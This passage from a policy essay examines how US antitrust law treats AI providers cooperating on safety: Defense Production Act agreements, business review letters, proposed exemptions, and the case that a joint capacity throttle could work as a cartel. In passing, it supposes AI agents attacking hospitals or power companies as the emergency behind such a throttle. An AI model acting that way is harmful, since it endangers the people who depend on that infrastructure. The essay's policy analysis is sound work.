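Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, agreed, at least about the safety talks his company was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks appear to be about safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

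In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One objected even to weighing safety against competition, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and the agencies have no expertise in safety. The Chamber chose the panel and doesn't say how many people answered, so the report is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

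Much of this disagreement comes from not specifying the form of cooperation. Kanter and Lehane were talking about safety work, which a court would probably allow. None of the officials said competitors could lawfully agree to cut output.

### Routes to legal protection

#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense, which by law includes protecting critical infrastructure. The president or an agency acting for him must first find that a condition exists that may directly threaten the national defense. The attorney general must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. It may also have a defense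 against customers' breach-of-contract claims if the emergency action was the main cause of the breach.

Past agreements have mostly helped the government obtain more goods or services. Shipping companies have used them to plan how to carry military cargo. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement on medical supplies. It took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency.

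Using Section 708 to cut supply would be unusual, but it is reasonable to argue for it if AI agents are attacking hospitals or power companies. The agreement would have to exist before the emergency. It could define the trigger, limit each cut to 72 hours and let an official start a cut with one message. Joining would be voluntary, so a provider could refuse.

#### Business review letters

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The answer, called a business review letter, covers only future conduct and only what the company disclosed. In 2014, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it didn't intend to challenge a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. In April 2020, the department took about a week to approve cooperation among medical distributors, under a faster procedure for the pandemic.

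AI providers could ask now for such a letter about shared incident warnings and would have a good chance of getting it. They would be less likely to get one about a simultaneous throttle, and it would not stop customers or states from suing. The department can also change its position. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on new ones in early 2026 but hadn't issued any when aicentral discussed the lack of guidelines in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

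#### A new exemption

Congress can directly exempt conduct from antitrust law, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. In 2026, senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy models. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach it to the annual defense bill. As described in September, the exemption would protect companies that share warnings but would not extend to a joint cut in service.

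An exemption for throttling would have to be much more detailed. It could require an outside party to determine that an emergency exists, limit how long the throttle lasts, and have a public official decide how much capacity to cut. It should also ban price increases during the throttle. Providers can't safely agree to such a ban themselves, because an agreement not to change prices is price fixing.

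### The case against an exemption

A joint capacity cut could make money for the companies that impose it. Suppose a 10 percent price increase reduces demand for tokens by about 5 percent. If providers together supplied 20 percent less and let prices rise until demand matched supply, prices would go up by about 56 percent and revenue by 25 percent. Companies that could profit this way might declare emergencies more often and end them more slowly. During the shortage of early 2026, providers mostly imposed limits rather than raising prices, but they were still competing for customers.

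The way providers calculate the cut can also favor established companies. If each company is capped at 40 percent of its average use over the past month, a large provider with steady use of 100 units falls to 40, a cut of 60 percent. A newcomer that grew from 5 units to 15 during the month has an average of about 10, so it falls to 4, a cut of 73 percent. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects more generally to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), an essay on how to structure safety talks, calls it a ruse.

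These objections are much stronger against an open-ended agreement to slow development than against a three-day throttle with frozen prices. But companies could renew a three-day throttle, and once they had the software and legal cover for a joint cut, they might be tempted to use them in an ordinary shortage. Nobody has shown that fear of antitrust law has stopped a provider from throttling in an emergency, and OpenAI's delay in the summer of 2026 had other causes.

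An antitrust exemption would also leave cooperation voluntary. A provider that expected to gain its rivals' customers could keep running at full speed, whereas a legal order would bind all providers.
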